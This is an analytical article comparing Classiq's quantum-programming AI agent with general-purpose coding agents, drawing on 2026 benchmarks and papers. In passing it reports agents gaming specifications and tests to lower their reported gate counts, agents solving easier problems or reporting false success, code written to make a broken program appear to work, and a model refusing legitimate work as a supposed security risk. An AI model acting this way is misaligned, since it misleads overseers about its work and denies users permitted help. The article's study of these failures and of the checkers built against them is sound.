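On its product page, Classiq promises "outputs you can trust rather than outputs you have to verify from scratch". In July, when it released the Assistant, Classiq advised users that "it's worth reviewing any program before you run it". The two statements are compatible if "from scratch" means gate by gate. A user can reasonably save a great deal of work by leaving the adder, the comparisons and the cleanup to the compiler, but still has to check two conditions and the number of rounds. This means reading only a few lines, but the missing condition and the extra round would show up there, and checking the rounds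 requires some knowledge of Grover's search.

### Completed programs that were still wrong

Ho and Li (2026), in *A Protocol-Guided LLM Agent for Quantum Program Synthesis and Execution*, measured the difference between finishing a program and getting it right. Their agents wrote Qiskit code, so the study didn't test Classiq's product.

The agents worked on three tasks. The first was to calculate the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule with a variational quantum eigensolver (VQE), in which an ordinary computer adjusts a circuit to lower the energy. The second was to divide the eight points of a ring into two groups using QAOA, so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The third was to design an image-comparison circuit, which an ordinary program then used to tell coats from shirts.

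Ho and Li ran each task ten times with each of four language models, both with and without a "protocol", for a total of 240 trials. The protocol was a file that specified the required format and some properties of a sensible circuit, such as that a QAOA circuit had to cover every link. It contained no finished circuits, angles or answers. With or without the protocol, the agent could submit up to five programs and received error messages from an automatic evaluator.

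| Measure | Without protocol | With protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | 96 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Average number of repairs | 2.56 | 0.75 |
| Average agent time | 55.7 seconds | 30.6 seconds |
| Hydrogen energies within chemical accuracy | 16 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The protocol raised the completion rate mainly by correcting the format of submissions. Without it, none of the 120 first submissions passed. Of these, 87 gave the application a name that the evaluator didn't support, and 81 described the problem in the wrong data format. The protocol told the agent which name and format to use. Classiq's skills and up-to-date documentation probably prevent similar errors.

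Completion was a poor guide to correctness. With the protocol, only one trial failed to complete across all three tasks, so at least 39 of the 40 hydrogen trials completed. Only 29 reached chemical accuracy, defined here as an error of at most 0.0016 hartree, a unit of energy used for molecules. At least ten programs therefore passed the evaluator but gave an inaccurate energy.

The image task produced a more basic failure. With the protocol, the language model Qwen wrote a circuit that used all its inputs and passed every check. The circuit was meant to produce a table of similarities between images, but the table had rank one, which for this kind of similarity means that every entry is 1, so the circuit treated all the images as identical. Qwen submitted the same code in all ten trials, so the ten failures are a single repeated mistake.

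Ho and Li found the problem by calculating the rank and then reading the code. "Completion denotes contract satisfaction, not scientific validity," they write. They add that their review may have missed other errors of meaning.

Even the circuits that passed this review weren't necessarily useful. On the image task, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 59%, depending on the language model and whether it had the protocol. Random guessing between the two categories would do about as well. The test used only ten images, so it is weak evidence about the method in general.

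Ho and Li also selected hydrogen programs from a separate set of 80 trials and ran them 210 times in total on three IBM quantum computers. The average error was 0.0242 hartree for programs written with the protocol and 0.0191 hartree for the others, about 15 and 12 times the limit for chemical accuracy. They selected programs differently for the two groups, so these figures can't be used to judge which programs were better. But the errors show that a program can pass its checks on a simulator and still be too inaccurate on a real machine.

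None of the four language models is among the strongest of 2026, so a newer one might complete more of the tasks without help. But a Qmod compiler wouldn't catch the fault in the image circuit either, because a circuit that treats all images alike can be valid. Finding the fault requires a task-specific test, such as checking that different images give different results.

### What a proof adds

Tests cover only particular inputs, and an ordinary computer generally can't simulate a large quantum program. A mathematical proof can cover every input without running the program. Several groups now write such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

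Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *QEDIA*. Their program applies a gate that is difficult to build directly. Each attempt may fail, so the program measures an auxiliary qubit to check, and retries if it failed, making up to N attempts. They proved that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4^(−N) for any initial state of the data qubit. With five attempts, that is at least 99.9%. Tests could support this figure for a few initial states, but the proof covers all of them and every value of N.

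They proved a Hoare triple, which consists of a condition on the state before the program runs, the program itself, and a condition on the state afterwards. In ordinary software a condition is either true or false, but in the quantum version a state can satisfy it to a degree between 0 and 1, which lets the proof deal with probabilities. The usual method works backwards from the final condition, calculating what must hold before each step.

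Google researchers have used this approach to design new quantum programs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher first writes a specification in Lean that states what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses. The specification leaves blanks for the program, its resource count and the proofs. Teams of agents using Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then fill in the blanks.

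The agents can edit the files they work with, so they could make the task easier by changing a definition or adding an assumption. A separate verifier therefore compares each submission with a protected copy of the specification and rejects it if the specification has changed or a proof is missing. Researchers don't have to check the proofs by hand.

The table shows four of their results. The cost is the number of error-corrected qubits multiplied by the number of T gates.

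| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse sine of a 25-bit number | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a molecule in a light-driven reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

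The inverse sine had the largest reduction in cost but depended least on proof. The agents first searched among circuits built from a restricted set of gates, which an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and reached a cost of 498,168. They then switched to Lean and reduced the cost to 415,200, still using circuits that the quick tests could have handled. Only the last step, to 369,800, needed gates outside the restricted set. Shirobokov and colleagues also note that a newer square-root circuit could cut the earlier method's cost by up to a factor of three, so the improvement over a method built from the best available parts may be closer to 100 times.

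Proof was essential for the other three tasks. The fusion program uses 4,338 error-corrected qubits, far too many to simulate in general. Its proof covers the whole calculation's error, the gate count and the return of every auxiliary qubit to zero. A proof like this would also reveal faults that may not show up in measurement counts, such as the wrong phase in Su and Yang's example.

Proof and compilation are different achievements, however. The program for the light-driven reaction needs more than 3.3 million rotation settings. The proof establishes that suitable settings exist and how many T gates they require, but doesn't list them. Researchers know how to calculate them, but nobody has done so for a program of this size. The program therefore has a proof but no complete list of gates to run, while Classiq's Grover program has a circuit but no proof. (The earlier method for the same reaction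 also lacks these settings.)

### What a proof costs

Ren and colleagues point out that proofs about quantum programs have usually required much manual work. Language models are reducing this work. In QEDIA, the models wrote the supporting library and the proofs for eleven programs under human supervision, and Lean checked the results.

Experts still have to prepare the foundations. Shirobokov and colleagues built their system for reasoning about quantum programs from scratch because Lean's existing program verification tools don't fit the mathematics of quantum conditions. The proofs also became long enough to strain the agents' memory and slow checking, so the researchers encouraged submissions that shortened them.

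Another approach is to prove most of the program once and let people or agents change only a small part. Suresh, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm*, do this for the main quantum step in factoring large numbers. Contributors choose how to split multiplications into smaller ones and must prove that their design meets a short list of requirements, such as never discarding a nonzero bit and returning every register to its initial value. Existing proofs then cover the rest, including the translation into a detailed circuit.

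Qmod also limits what programmers can write so that the software can handle the rest. Suresh and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that their translation is correct, while Qmod users rely on Classiq's compiler. But Qmod works for many kinds of program, not just one algorithm.

Suresh and colleagues also warn that AI may produce correct results faster than researchers can understand them. This could be a problem for a company that wants to maintain its programs for years. A proof shows that the current version meets the specification, but the company's engineers still need to understand the program well enough to decide what to change.

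### How a specification can be wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification describes what the user wanted, as Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Lean-QuantumAlg*. Their framework separates the parts that Lean checks from the problem descriptions that people have to review. Once someone had audited the shared framework, people had to review less than 1% of the source code that each of nine algorithms, including Grover's search, drew on.

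For the Grover request, a suitable specification might require the program to return a pair that meets both conditions with a probability of at least 90%. The correct program would pass, and all four faulty versions would fail. But if the language model wrote the specification and left out the condition on the sum, the one-round program would pass with a probability of 100%. The user would still have to check the specification against the original request.

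Experts can make mistakes in specifications too. In work by Shirobokov and colleagues, some agents lowered their reported Toffoli counts by exploiting how a specification counted those gates, without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, so the researchers had to change the specification.

The researchers avoided a similar loophole in the enzyme task, where the program estimates energies. If the specification had covered only the lowest energy, an empty circuit could have passed by always returning a number close to the known answer. They therefore required the same circuit to work for every energy level within 0.1 hartree of the lowest, which no single fixed answer can do.

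A specification can also be too strict. The one for the light-driven reaction requires correct results for every possible input, including states that can't occur in nature. The researchers kept this requirement for a fair comparison with earlier work, but it prevents the agents from finding programs that use fewer resources and work only for realistic states.

Even a sound specification may describe a calculation that doesn't answer the practical question. Chemists want to know the order of the enzyme's closely spaced energy states because it affects how the enzyme reacts with drugs. The specification allows an error of 0.001 hartree, but the gap between two of the most important states is smaller than that. The specification's simplified model of the enzyme also leaves out electron orbitals that change the energies by more than this gap. Ordinary computers can already solve this model.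 Shirobokov and colleagues chose it because it is a standard benchmark, and they expect their improvements to carry over to larger models that could determine the order.

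## Whether a specialized agent beats general-purpose coding agents

Users who have to check a program against their original request anyway could ask a general-purpose coding agent to write it. Claude Code and Codex can write Qiskit, run it on a simulator and correct their mistakes without a Classiq subscription. Classiq's plugin works inside those same agents and uses the same language models. Its value to a company that already has Claude Code therefore depends on how much Qmod, the compiler and Classiq's instructions add.

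### Classiq's argument and its own tests

On its product page, Classiq gives four reasons why general AI tools struggle with quantum programming:

- good quantum code is scarce, so language models have little to learn from
- interfaces and methods change quickly, so older examples stop working
- efficient code has to respect hardware limits, such as which qubits are connected
- quantum algorithms don't follow templates, so matching patterns isn't enough

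The fifth part of the argument is the claim in Classiq's July blog post that language models handle intent better than gate-level detail.

In the same post, Classiq said that its agent outperforms general-purpose tools in the company's own testing, "and the tougher the work, the wider the gap". Neither the post nor the product page gives the tasks, competing tools or scores. Readers can't tell whether the other tools wrote Qiskit or Qmod, whether they could run their code, or how Classiq measured difficulty. For example, a general-purpose agent would probably do badly if it had to write Qmod without the documentation, but that would only show that the documentation is useful.

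Because the same specialists write the benchmarks and curate the library, the comparison could also favour the kinds of problem the library already covers.

Siegelwax, an outsider, has informally compared Quantum AI, an earlier Classiq tool, with its rivals. Siegelwax was already impressed by the tool, reporting in *The Dracarys Award* (2025) that it completed each of several molecular simulations in about three and a half minutes from one short prompt. In *Classiq Quantum AI is self-correcting*, Siegelwax then asked it and four chatbots to turn Peter Shor's paper on factoring into code.

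ChatGPT and Grok stopped without a solution, and Perplexity reported success although its code produced errors. Gemini eventually produced circuits to factor 15 and 21, after Siegelwax had repeatedly run its code and pasted the errors back. Quantum AI first produced placeholder code, then error handling that made a broken program appear to work. After some prompting, it debugged its own code, produced circuits for 15, 21 and 35, and ran them on Classiq's simulator. It later estimated that factoring 8,633 would take 28 qubits, but the circuit needed 34. The largest number it managed was 1,517.

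The trial was uneven in two ways. Siegelwax told the chatbots to use Qrisp, because they could too easily have copied existing Qiskit code. Quantum AI could also run its own code, while Gemini couldn't. Siegelwax was most impressed that Quantum AI corrected its own errors, but a general-purpose coding agent with a simulator can do that too.

### Scarce training data

Training on quantum code helped older language models. *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier results from Qiskit HumanEval, a benchmark that uses unit tests to check short Qiskit programs written by a language model. In those results, a 20-billion-parameter Granite model passed 20.8% of the tasks before additional training on Qiskit code and 46.5% afterwards.

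In March 2026, Novo and colleagues gave the benchmark's 151 tasks to newer general-purpose models without such training. With one attempt per task and no outside help, several passed 60% to 70% of them. These models had probably seen more Qiskit code than the older ones, and they were better at programming in general. The scarcity of quantum code no longer kept their scores below those of a model specialized in it.

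The comparison with the specialized model isn't exact, because the earlier study that tested it probably used a smaller set of tasks. All six scores from that study are percentages that are possible with 101 tasks but not with 151. Still, the best recent models lead by more than 20 percentage points, which is a large gap for a change of tasks to explain.

None of this tests Qmod, which is probably much scarcer than Qiskit in training data. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) chose Qiskit over Q# for their benchmark partly because Python toolkits are more common in training data, which they considered fairer to general-purpose models. Programmers can write Qmod inside Python, so a language model's training data already covers much of the syntax. The model still has to use `|=` to assign a quantum value, label the right inputs as const, and call only library functions that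 exist.

Classiq's first premise therefore also counts against Classiq, unless its library and skills make up for the missing examples. They may well do so, because a language model can learn a lot from a few relevant examples in its prompt. But someone using Qiskit doesn't have this disadvantage to overcome.

### Changing interfaces

General-purpose agents can also look up current documentation. Novo and colleagues tested this with retrieval, in which a program finds passages relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt. They then tested agents that also ran the code and received error messages. The table shows pass rates for some of the models, as percentages of tasks.

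| Language model | Prompt only | With retrieval | Agent, one repair | Agent, up to five repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 80.8 | 85.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5 | 64.9 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6 | 60.3 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| Gemini Pro 3 | 68.9 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 45.0 | 56.9 |

Retrieval helped some models slightly and made others worse. When Novo and colleagues tuned the method on OpenAI's models, retrieving documentation alone didn't consistently improve scores, but retrieving both documentation and Qiskit's source code raised them by one to four percentage points. Retrieving four passages worked best, and retrieving ten or more lowered the scores. Adding code from related Qiskit packages also made the results worse, apparently because much of it was irrelevant.

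Researchers had been trying retrieval for quantum code since at least 2025. Cruz-Benito and Faro mention PennyLang, a collection of more than 3,000 code samples for use with retrieval, and QHackBench, the same group's benchmark of hackathon problems. Both use PennyLane, Xanadu's Python toolkit.

Retrieval would probably help a language model more with Qmod than with Qiskit, since the model has more to learn about Qmod. The documentation server may also work better than the method Novo and colleagues used, because the agent can decide when to search and what for. But their results suggest that more documentation doesn't always improve the code.

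Repairs helped every model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 104 correct programs with the prompt alone and 129 with up to five repairs, but the whole benchmark took 1,363 seconds instead of 582. The result supports the repair loop in Classiq's agent, but Claude Code and Codex use the same kind of loop.

The agents' scores are higher than a user should expect, though. An agent could see which of the benchmark's own tests its program had failed, and then it tried again. Real users rarely have a complete set of tests to give their agent. Novo and colleagues also note that the benchmark is public, so the models may have seen some of the tasks during training.

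The benchmark can't confirm or refute Classiq's claim about harder work either, because only five of its tasks count as advanced. The strongest models solved about two of them.

### Known algorithms and new problems

Some quantum algorithms partly follow a template, contrary to the claim that they follow none. In Grover's search, for example, a language model can learn the fixed part from textbooks but has to write the search condition itself.

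Cruz-Benito and Faro, who work at IBM, the developer of Qiskit, found a large difference between the two. They translated 350 exercises from Microsoft's QuantumKatas from Q# into Qiskit and gave them to 16 language models. Each model attempted every exercise with seven kinds of prompt, making 39,200 runs in total. The models couldn't run or revise their programs. In most cases, a simulator compared the quantum state a program produced with the correct one, a check that can also reveal a wrong phase.

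With its best prompt, the weakest model passed 32.3% of the exercises and the strongest 83.1%. Averages over all the models varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Passed |
|---|---|
| Simon's algorithm | 82.1% |
| Basic gates | 81.6% |
| Distinguishing between quantum operations | 40.0% |
| Solving logic problems with Grover's search | 34.4% |

Simon's algorithm finds a hidden pattern in a function, and a textbook version needs few changes. In the last topic, the model has to turn a logical formula into a circuit that marks the values satisfying the formula. This is the same kind of work as writing the conditions in Classiq's Grover example.

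These results fit Classiq's view that following a pattern isn't enough for harder problems, and they suggest where Qmod might help. In Qiskit, a model that interprets the formula correctly still has to build the circuit that checks it, usually with spare qubits that it must reset. In Qmod, it could write the condition almost as it appears in the exercise and leave the rest to the compiler. However, the low score could come from misinterpreting the formulas or from building the circuits incorrectly, and a better compiler wouldn't help if the models mostly misinterpreted the formulas. Cruz-Benito and Faro didn't test Qmod.

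The scores also combine strong and weak models. The leading proprietary models averaged 26.1 percentage points higher than the open ones, so these scores understate what a customer would get from a leading coding agent. Such an agent could also run its code and try again.

### One agent with four frameworks

Classiq's argument depends on the same language model doing better with the right software underneath it. In *ORBIT-Q*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this idea with software other than Classiq's. They wrote 12 research-level tasks, such as optimizing a shallow 512-qubit circuit, and had the same agent attempt them with four quantum programming frameworks. They also tried several other language models with TensorCircuit-NG, the framework that did best.

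| Agent and language model | Framework | Tasks passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | TensorCircuit-NG | 10 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | PennyLane | 8 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | TorchQuantum | 4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | MindQuantum | 4 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | TensorCircuit-NG | 9 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | TensorCircuit-NG | 7 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | TensorCircuit-NG | 6 |

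Changing the framework made at least as much difference as changing the language model. With only 12 tasks, the gap between 10 and 8 could easily be luck, but the gap between 10 and 4 is less likely to be. PennyLane probably appears more often in training data than TensorCircuit-NG, yet it didn't do better. Apparently, a less familiar framework can compete if it suits the work. This result is the best outside support for Classiq's general idea.

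The tasks suit some frameworks better than others. Most tasks involve tuning a circuit's parameters, and Zhang and Chen included only frameworks that can automatically calculate how a small change in each parameter affects the result. They excluded general circuit-building toolkits because these can't do this automatically. Qmod wasn't among the four frameworks included.

Zhang and Chen also found that agents could pass the numerical tests without doing the assigned task. Some did the calculation with general Python libraries instead of the required framework, and others solved an easier problem. GPT-5.5 therefore reviewed the code of each submission, and human experts decided the unclear cases. Two of the failures with Claude Opus 4.8 occurred because the model misclassified the work as a cybersecurity risk and refused to continue.

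Even the best programs were slower than those written by experts. On the tasks it passed, Codex with TensorCircuit-NG produced programs that took on average about 2.2 times as long to run. With MindQuantum, they took 10.1 times as long. These are running times for simulations on ordinary computers, so they don't measure the size of a circuit on a quantum chip. Newer language models may have narrowed the gap since July.

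One of their experiments is a rough test of what a skill can add. They gave Codex a checklist of ways to make TensorCircuit-NG programs faster. With it, Codex used 42% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), and the estimated cost of all 12 tasks fell from $18.00 to $13.29. But Codex still passed 10 of the 12 tasks, and its programs were no faster on average.

Ho and Li's protocol, by contrast, greatly increased the number of completed programs, mainly by correcting their format. Classiq's skills will probably make a large difference where the language model doesn't know Qmod, and mostly save time where it does.

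### Circuits designed by Claude

In October 2026, researchers from Harvard University and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave Claude the kind of work that Classiq leaves to its compiler. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had it design eight circuits for numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. Larger programs are built from circuits like these, and in many practical problems a few of them use most of the resources.

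Claude received each specification in plain language and wrote Python code that generated a circuit. A separate program checked the circuit and returned either errors or a score, which Claude used to revise the design. The score was the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the largest number of qubits in use at once, so halving one while doubling the other would leave it unchanged. The search followed several approaches at once and kept the promising ones. The model was Claude Mythos 5, according to *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that also draws on the project's public code.

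An ordinary computer can check these circuits even when they are large. Their gates turn each string of 0s and 1s into one other string, sometimes with a change of sign, so the evaluator can follow one input at a time without tracking every amplitude. For the circuit that 林 describes in most detail, the evaluator checks the answer, the phase and whether every spare qubit has returned to zero, and a circuit fails if it gives the right answer but doesn't reset those qubits.

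In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuits used fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best published circuits. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes some of the improvements as an order of magnitude or more.

The eighth task was modular inversion, which means finding a number's reciprocal in arithmetic that wraps around. When numbers wrap at 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Elliptic curve calculations, which are widely used in cryptography, need this operation.

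Claude adapted divsteps, a method Bernstein and Yang published for ordinary computers in 2019. In each round of the method, the next step depends on the current numbers. A quantum circuit can't read those numbers to pick a step, since they may be in superposition, so it has to include the gates for every possible step. Each round must also be reversible, which normally means keeping a record of the steps taken. At one qubit per round, that record would take more than 500 qubits over the 533 rounds in Claude's circuit.

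Claude's design avoids storing much of this record by working out some of the earlier choices from the numbers that remain. This takes extra gates, so the circuit works out only the choices that need few of them and stores the rest. Gu and colleagues call this a new architecture and say it makes divsteps practical for reversible arithmetic on whole numbers for the first time.

One version adds two points on a 256-bit elliptic curve with 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits, including the cleanup. Other versions use fewer gates and more qubits, or the reverse. The project has no single earlier circuit as a baseline for this task, so there is no overall improvement factor to compare with those of the other seven tasks.

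The search for this circuit took about 53 hours. According to Anthropic's account, as reported by 林, people wrote the initial instructions and occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely. Anthropic has an interest in showing what Claude can do, but others can run the public circuits and evaluator.

A circuit can pass the evaluator and still fail on some inputs. For the elliptic curve task, the evaluator tests 100,000 random inputs and accepts up to 20 failures, or 0.02%. Claude's circuit uses this allowance by stopping after 533 rounds, because few inputs need more. A Lean proof shows that 590 rounds are enough for every input. The proof also covers how the circuit recovers earlier choices, but not the whole circuit or its gate count. This is a weaker guarantee than the proofs that Shirobokov and colleagues required of their agents, though rare failures may be acceptable in some algorithms.

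### What this means for gate-level detail

The results contradict the broad form of Classiq's premise. In July, the company listed uncomputation and the reuse of spare qubits among the tasks language models are less suited to. Three months later, Gu and colleagues reported that Claude had done both well enough to improve on circuits designed by experts.

However, their conditions were very different from those of a typical request to Classiq's agent. Claude had an automatic check for every design and could spend days improving a single operation. It also wrote programs that generated gates, so it didn't have to track millions of them individually. A user who wants a small knapsack program expects an answer in minutes and probably has no automatic way to check it.

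Language models seem less reliable at this work without such a check. Cruz-Benito and Faro had Claude Code and IBM's Qiskit Code Assistant draft their translation of the QuantumKatas, then had to make substantial changes by hand to about 30% of the exercises. Most of those exercises involved measurement, auxiliary qubits or circuits with several groups of qubits, where Q# and Qiskit follow different conventions. A compiler that manages auxiliary qubits automatically would make some of these changes unnecessary.

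Classiq's division of labour therefore still makes sense for ordinary requests, but mainly because it saves time and prevents routine mistakes. It no longer follows that a language model should avoid working with gates directly. Classiq could use a search like Claude's to add better implementations to its library. The synthesis engine could then choose from them for any Qmod program.

### Hardware limits

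SoftBank's *How Compact Can Quantum Circuits Get?* explains that in quantum phase estimation, a more precise answer needs more auxiliary qubits. The circuit's depth and gate count grow in proportion, until current machines can no longer run it reliably. SoftBank studied how far Qmod and other software could compress such circuits for Reimei, a Quantinuum computer. The study tested compilers, and a company could use a better compiler with or without an AI agent.

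A general-purpose agent that writes Qiskit can also call a compiler that fits the circuit to the machine. Classiq may have an advantage because its engine can choose a different implementation of a whole function. The three benchmarks don't measure this advantage, because none of them scores how well circuits fit a machine.

General-purpose models can also work on hardware problems directly. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), Crichigno and Flammia of Phasecraft, another quantum software company, gave three compilation problems to agents based on Claude. An exact checker that the agents couldn't change verified all 19 submissions the paper reports.

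In the problem closest to Classiq's premise, the agents had to arrange a simulation on an eight-by-eight grid where only neighbouring qubits can interact. They used 73% fewer SWAPs than a standard method, but that method was easy to beat, since a simple rule had already done so in every case before the agents started. In another problem, the agents reduced the number of controlled-NOTs in eight-qubit circuits by up to 66%. Their circuits for up to four qubits used the fewest controlled-NOTs possible.

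As in the work by Gu and colleagues, the agents needed a reliable checker. An agent also wrote the checkers, in dialogue with a researcher. One early draft would have accepted circuits that skipped uncomputation and used half the resources of correct ones. Crichigno and Flammia found this fault before the competition began because they tested each checker on deliberately broken circuits.

### A comparison that would decide the matter

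Nobody has yet published a test of the same language model on the same tasks with and without Classiq's software. The plugin makes such a test fairly easy to set up, because Claude Code or Codex can run with or without it. Three versions would be enough to separate the main effects:

| Version | Language | What the agent can use |
|---|---|---|
| General | Qiskit | Qiskit's documentation, compiler and simulator |
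| Qmod only | Qmod | Classiq's public documentation and library, compiler and simulator |
| Full Classiq | Qmod | The same, plus Classiq's skills and documentation server |

A customer would be paying for the difference between the general and full versions. If the Qmod-only version did as well as the full one, the advantage would come from the language and compiler, and the skills would add little. If the Qmod-only version did worse than the general one, that would suggest unfamiliarity with Qmod is a handicap, and the full version's results would show whether the skills overcome it.

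All three versions should have the same limits on time, cost and number of attempts. People outside Classiq should write the tasks and keep them private, so that neither the language model nor the library already contains the answers. The tests should stay hidden from the agents, unlike those in the repair loop that Novo and colleagues used. Some tasks should closely resemble examples in Classiq's library and others should not, because a lead on the first kind alone would mean the agent is mostly good at finding the right example.

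The graders would need to count programs that run but give a wrong answer separately from those that crash, since users are more likely to miss a wrong answer than a crash. They could then compile the correct programs for the same machine and compare their width, depth and gate counts. An expert's solution to each task would show how much room for improvement remains. To test the claim that Classiq's lead grows with difficulty, the experts would have to rate how hard each task is before seeing any results.

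The test would also need to be larger than *ORBIT-Q*. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% would take about 290 tasks per version by the usual statistical standards, or perhaps fewer if all three versions attempt the same tasks. There are enough QuantumKatas, but they are public, and many require a particular operation on particular qubits, so Qmod would be of little help. Classiq also limits who can install the plugin, so an outside group could run the test only if the company or a customer with access took part.

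## Comparable agents from IBM, Pasqal, Haiqu and qBraid

Other companies and research groups have built agents that write quantum programs, some before Classiq did. In Classiq's April announcement, Minerbi said that AI in quantum computing had "so far been limited to helping write code" and that Classiq's software is "the only stack designed to be natively understood by large language models". The other groups' work is a test of both claims.

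### Whether AI had only helped write code

Taken literally, the first statement covers every kind of AI, and it was years out of date. *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows* (Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which a controller trained by trial and error adjusted a qubit in real time.

Minerbi probably meant language models, but those had also gone further. In 2025, Cao, Zhang and colleagues published k-agents, a system that *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (2026) lists among earlier work. Its agents planned and ran experiments on a superconducting quantum processor for hours and produced entangled states about as well as human experimenters do.

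The earlier research system most like Classiq's agent is probably *QAgent*, which Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed to turn requests in ordinary language into OpenQASM, a low-level language that spells out a circuit's gates. They first released their paper in August 2025 and have probably revised it since, so some results may be newer.

QAgent first splits the request into tasks, then checks this plan against a description of each standard circuit, including the number of qubits it needs. In one example, the first plan for adding two 5-bit numbers leaves no room for the carries, and the agent corrects it during this check. For circuits with a regular pattern, the agent studies examples of several sizes and extends the pattern. For harder ones, such as adders, it writes Python that calls ready-made circuit-building functions. In both cases it runs the result, reads any errors and tries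 again. Finally, it adjusts the control signals to the current frequencies of the chip's qubits.

Fu and colleagues tested QAgent on 12 standard circuits and on 15 tasks that combined two, three or four of them. The table shows how often the first program was correct, in percent:

| Language model | One circuit | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 59 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
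| Devstral, 24 billion | 87 | 65 | 34 | 26 |
| Qwen, 30 billion | 97 | 89 | 77 | 73 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | 98 | 94 | 94 | 88 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

A program counted as correct if its simulated measurement counts matched those of a reference circuit, a test that can miss a wrong phase.

The ready-made functions greatly improved the results. With the largest Qwen model, an earlier method that used only prompting got the adder right 4% of the time, while the agent that could call the functions got it right every time. In another test, removing the descriptions of the functions cut that agent's average score from 87% to 18%. These results support Classiq's view that a language model should build on tested components, but they also show that someone else was already using that approach.

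QAgent's calibration results came from simulation. When the qubits' frequencies drifted by 0.2 MHz, the circuits' average fidelity (how closely they match the ideal) fell to 63%, and calibration raised it to 89%. Fu and colleagues also compared QAgent with three other tools, including IBM's Qiskit Code Assistant, on three simple circuits. QAgent scored above 0.99 and the others between 0.83 and 0.97, but only QAgent corrected for the drift, so the comparison is weak evidence of which tool writes better programs.

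A defender of Minerbi's statement could still say that QAgent's output is code. IBM's tools are harder to explain away. The Qiskit Code Assistant, a language model trained to write Qiskit, does fit the description. But by mid-March 2026, IBM's *Qiskit MCP Servers* documented four servers that give other companies' AI tools further abilities:

- one builds and compiles circuits on the user's own computer
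- one compares IBM's quantum computers, submits jobs to them and fetches the results
- one optimizes circuits with IBM's AI-based compiler
- one connects to the Code Assistant, for Premium Plan customers only

An agent with these servers could therefore go from a request to results from a real chip more than five weeks before Classiq's announcement.

At least one person had already worked this way. Quantum Vibecoding's *AI Runs Quantum Experiment* reports measurements taken on quantum hardware on 10 February 2026. According to the project's *Methodology*, the person described each experiment in ordinary language, and Claude Code wrote the program, submitted it through MCP servers and analysed the results. The person decided what to investigate and when to doubt an answer. The project reports more than 100 experiments and six replications of published papers, though some may date from after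 April.

qBraid, a platform that offers quantum computers from several manufacturers, has a similar product. qBraid's *Agent Mode* describes an agent that writes and runs Python, submits jobs to quantum hardware once the user approves, and explains the results. The page has no date, so it can't show what was available before 23 April.

Even without qBraid, Minerbi's statement was wrong, as Classiq's own Quantum AI had already shown in 2025.

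### Whether only Classiq's software suits language models

The second statement is harder to test because Classiq doesn't define "natively understood". A language model can learn about quantum software in at least four ways, and whether the statement is true depends on which of them counts.

The most literal reading is that the model learned the language in training and can write it without looking anything up. IBM fits this reading better because it trained a model on Qiskit, while Classiq's plugin relies on general-purpose models.

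Other quantum agents can also look things up, as Classiq's does. QAgent retrieves examples and descriptions of functions. qBraid's *MCP Server* lists more than 80 tools that let an agent check a circuit, estimate the cost of a job or look up a machine's latest calibration. qBraid's documentation is also designed for language models, and opens with instructions for AI agents, such as to install the newest packages and not to rely on version numbers from memory.

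Skills aren't unique to Classiq today either, though the other examples may all be later than April. TensorCircuit-NG's *Agentic Quantum Research* offers skills for speeding up programs, checking their mathematics and translating them from Qiskit or PennyLane. Pasqal also built its agent from skills.

Classiq's best argument is its language, Qmod. The compiler chooses the gates, so a language model has less to get wrong. But this helps people for the same reason, and Qrisp offers some of the same convenience. Qmod may well be easier for language models to use than its rivals, but Classiq hasn't published a test that shows this. The word "natively" also fits poorly with a plugin that needs seven skills and a documentation server.

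So the claim is false if it refers to training a model or supplying it with context, and unproven if it means that Qmod is the easiest language for a model to write in.

Newer systems have made the claim even less plausible. 肖 (2026) reports in *量子计算操作系统“穹希”发布* that the Chinese company 国光量超 has released QuanSi 1.0, a quantum computing operating system with built-in language models. Users make requests in ordinary language, and agents write programs and help run the equipment. An authorized engineer must approve high-risk operations. The report gives no test results.

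### Pasqal's agent

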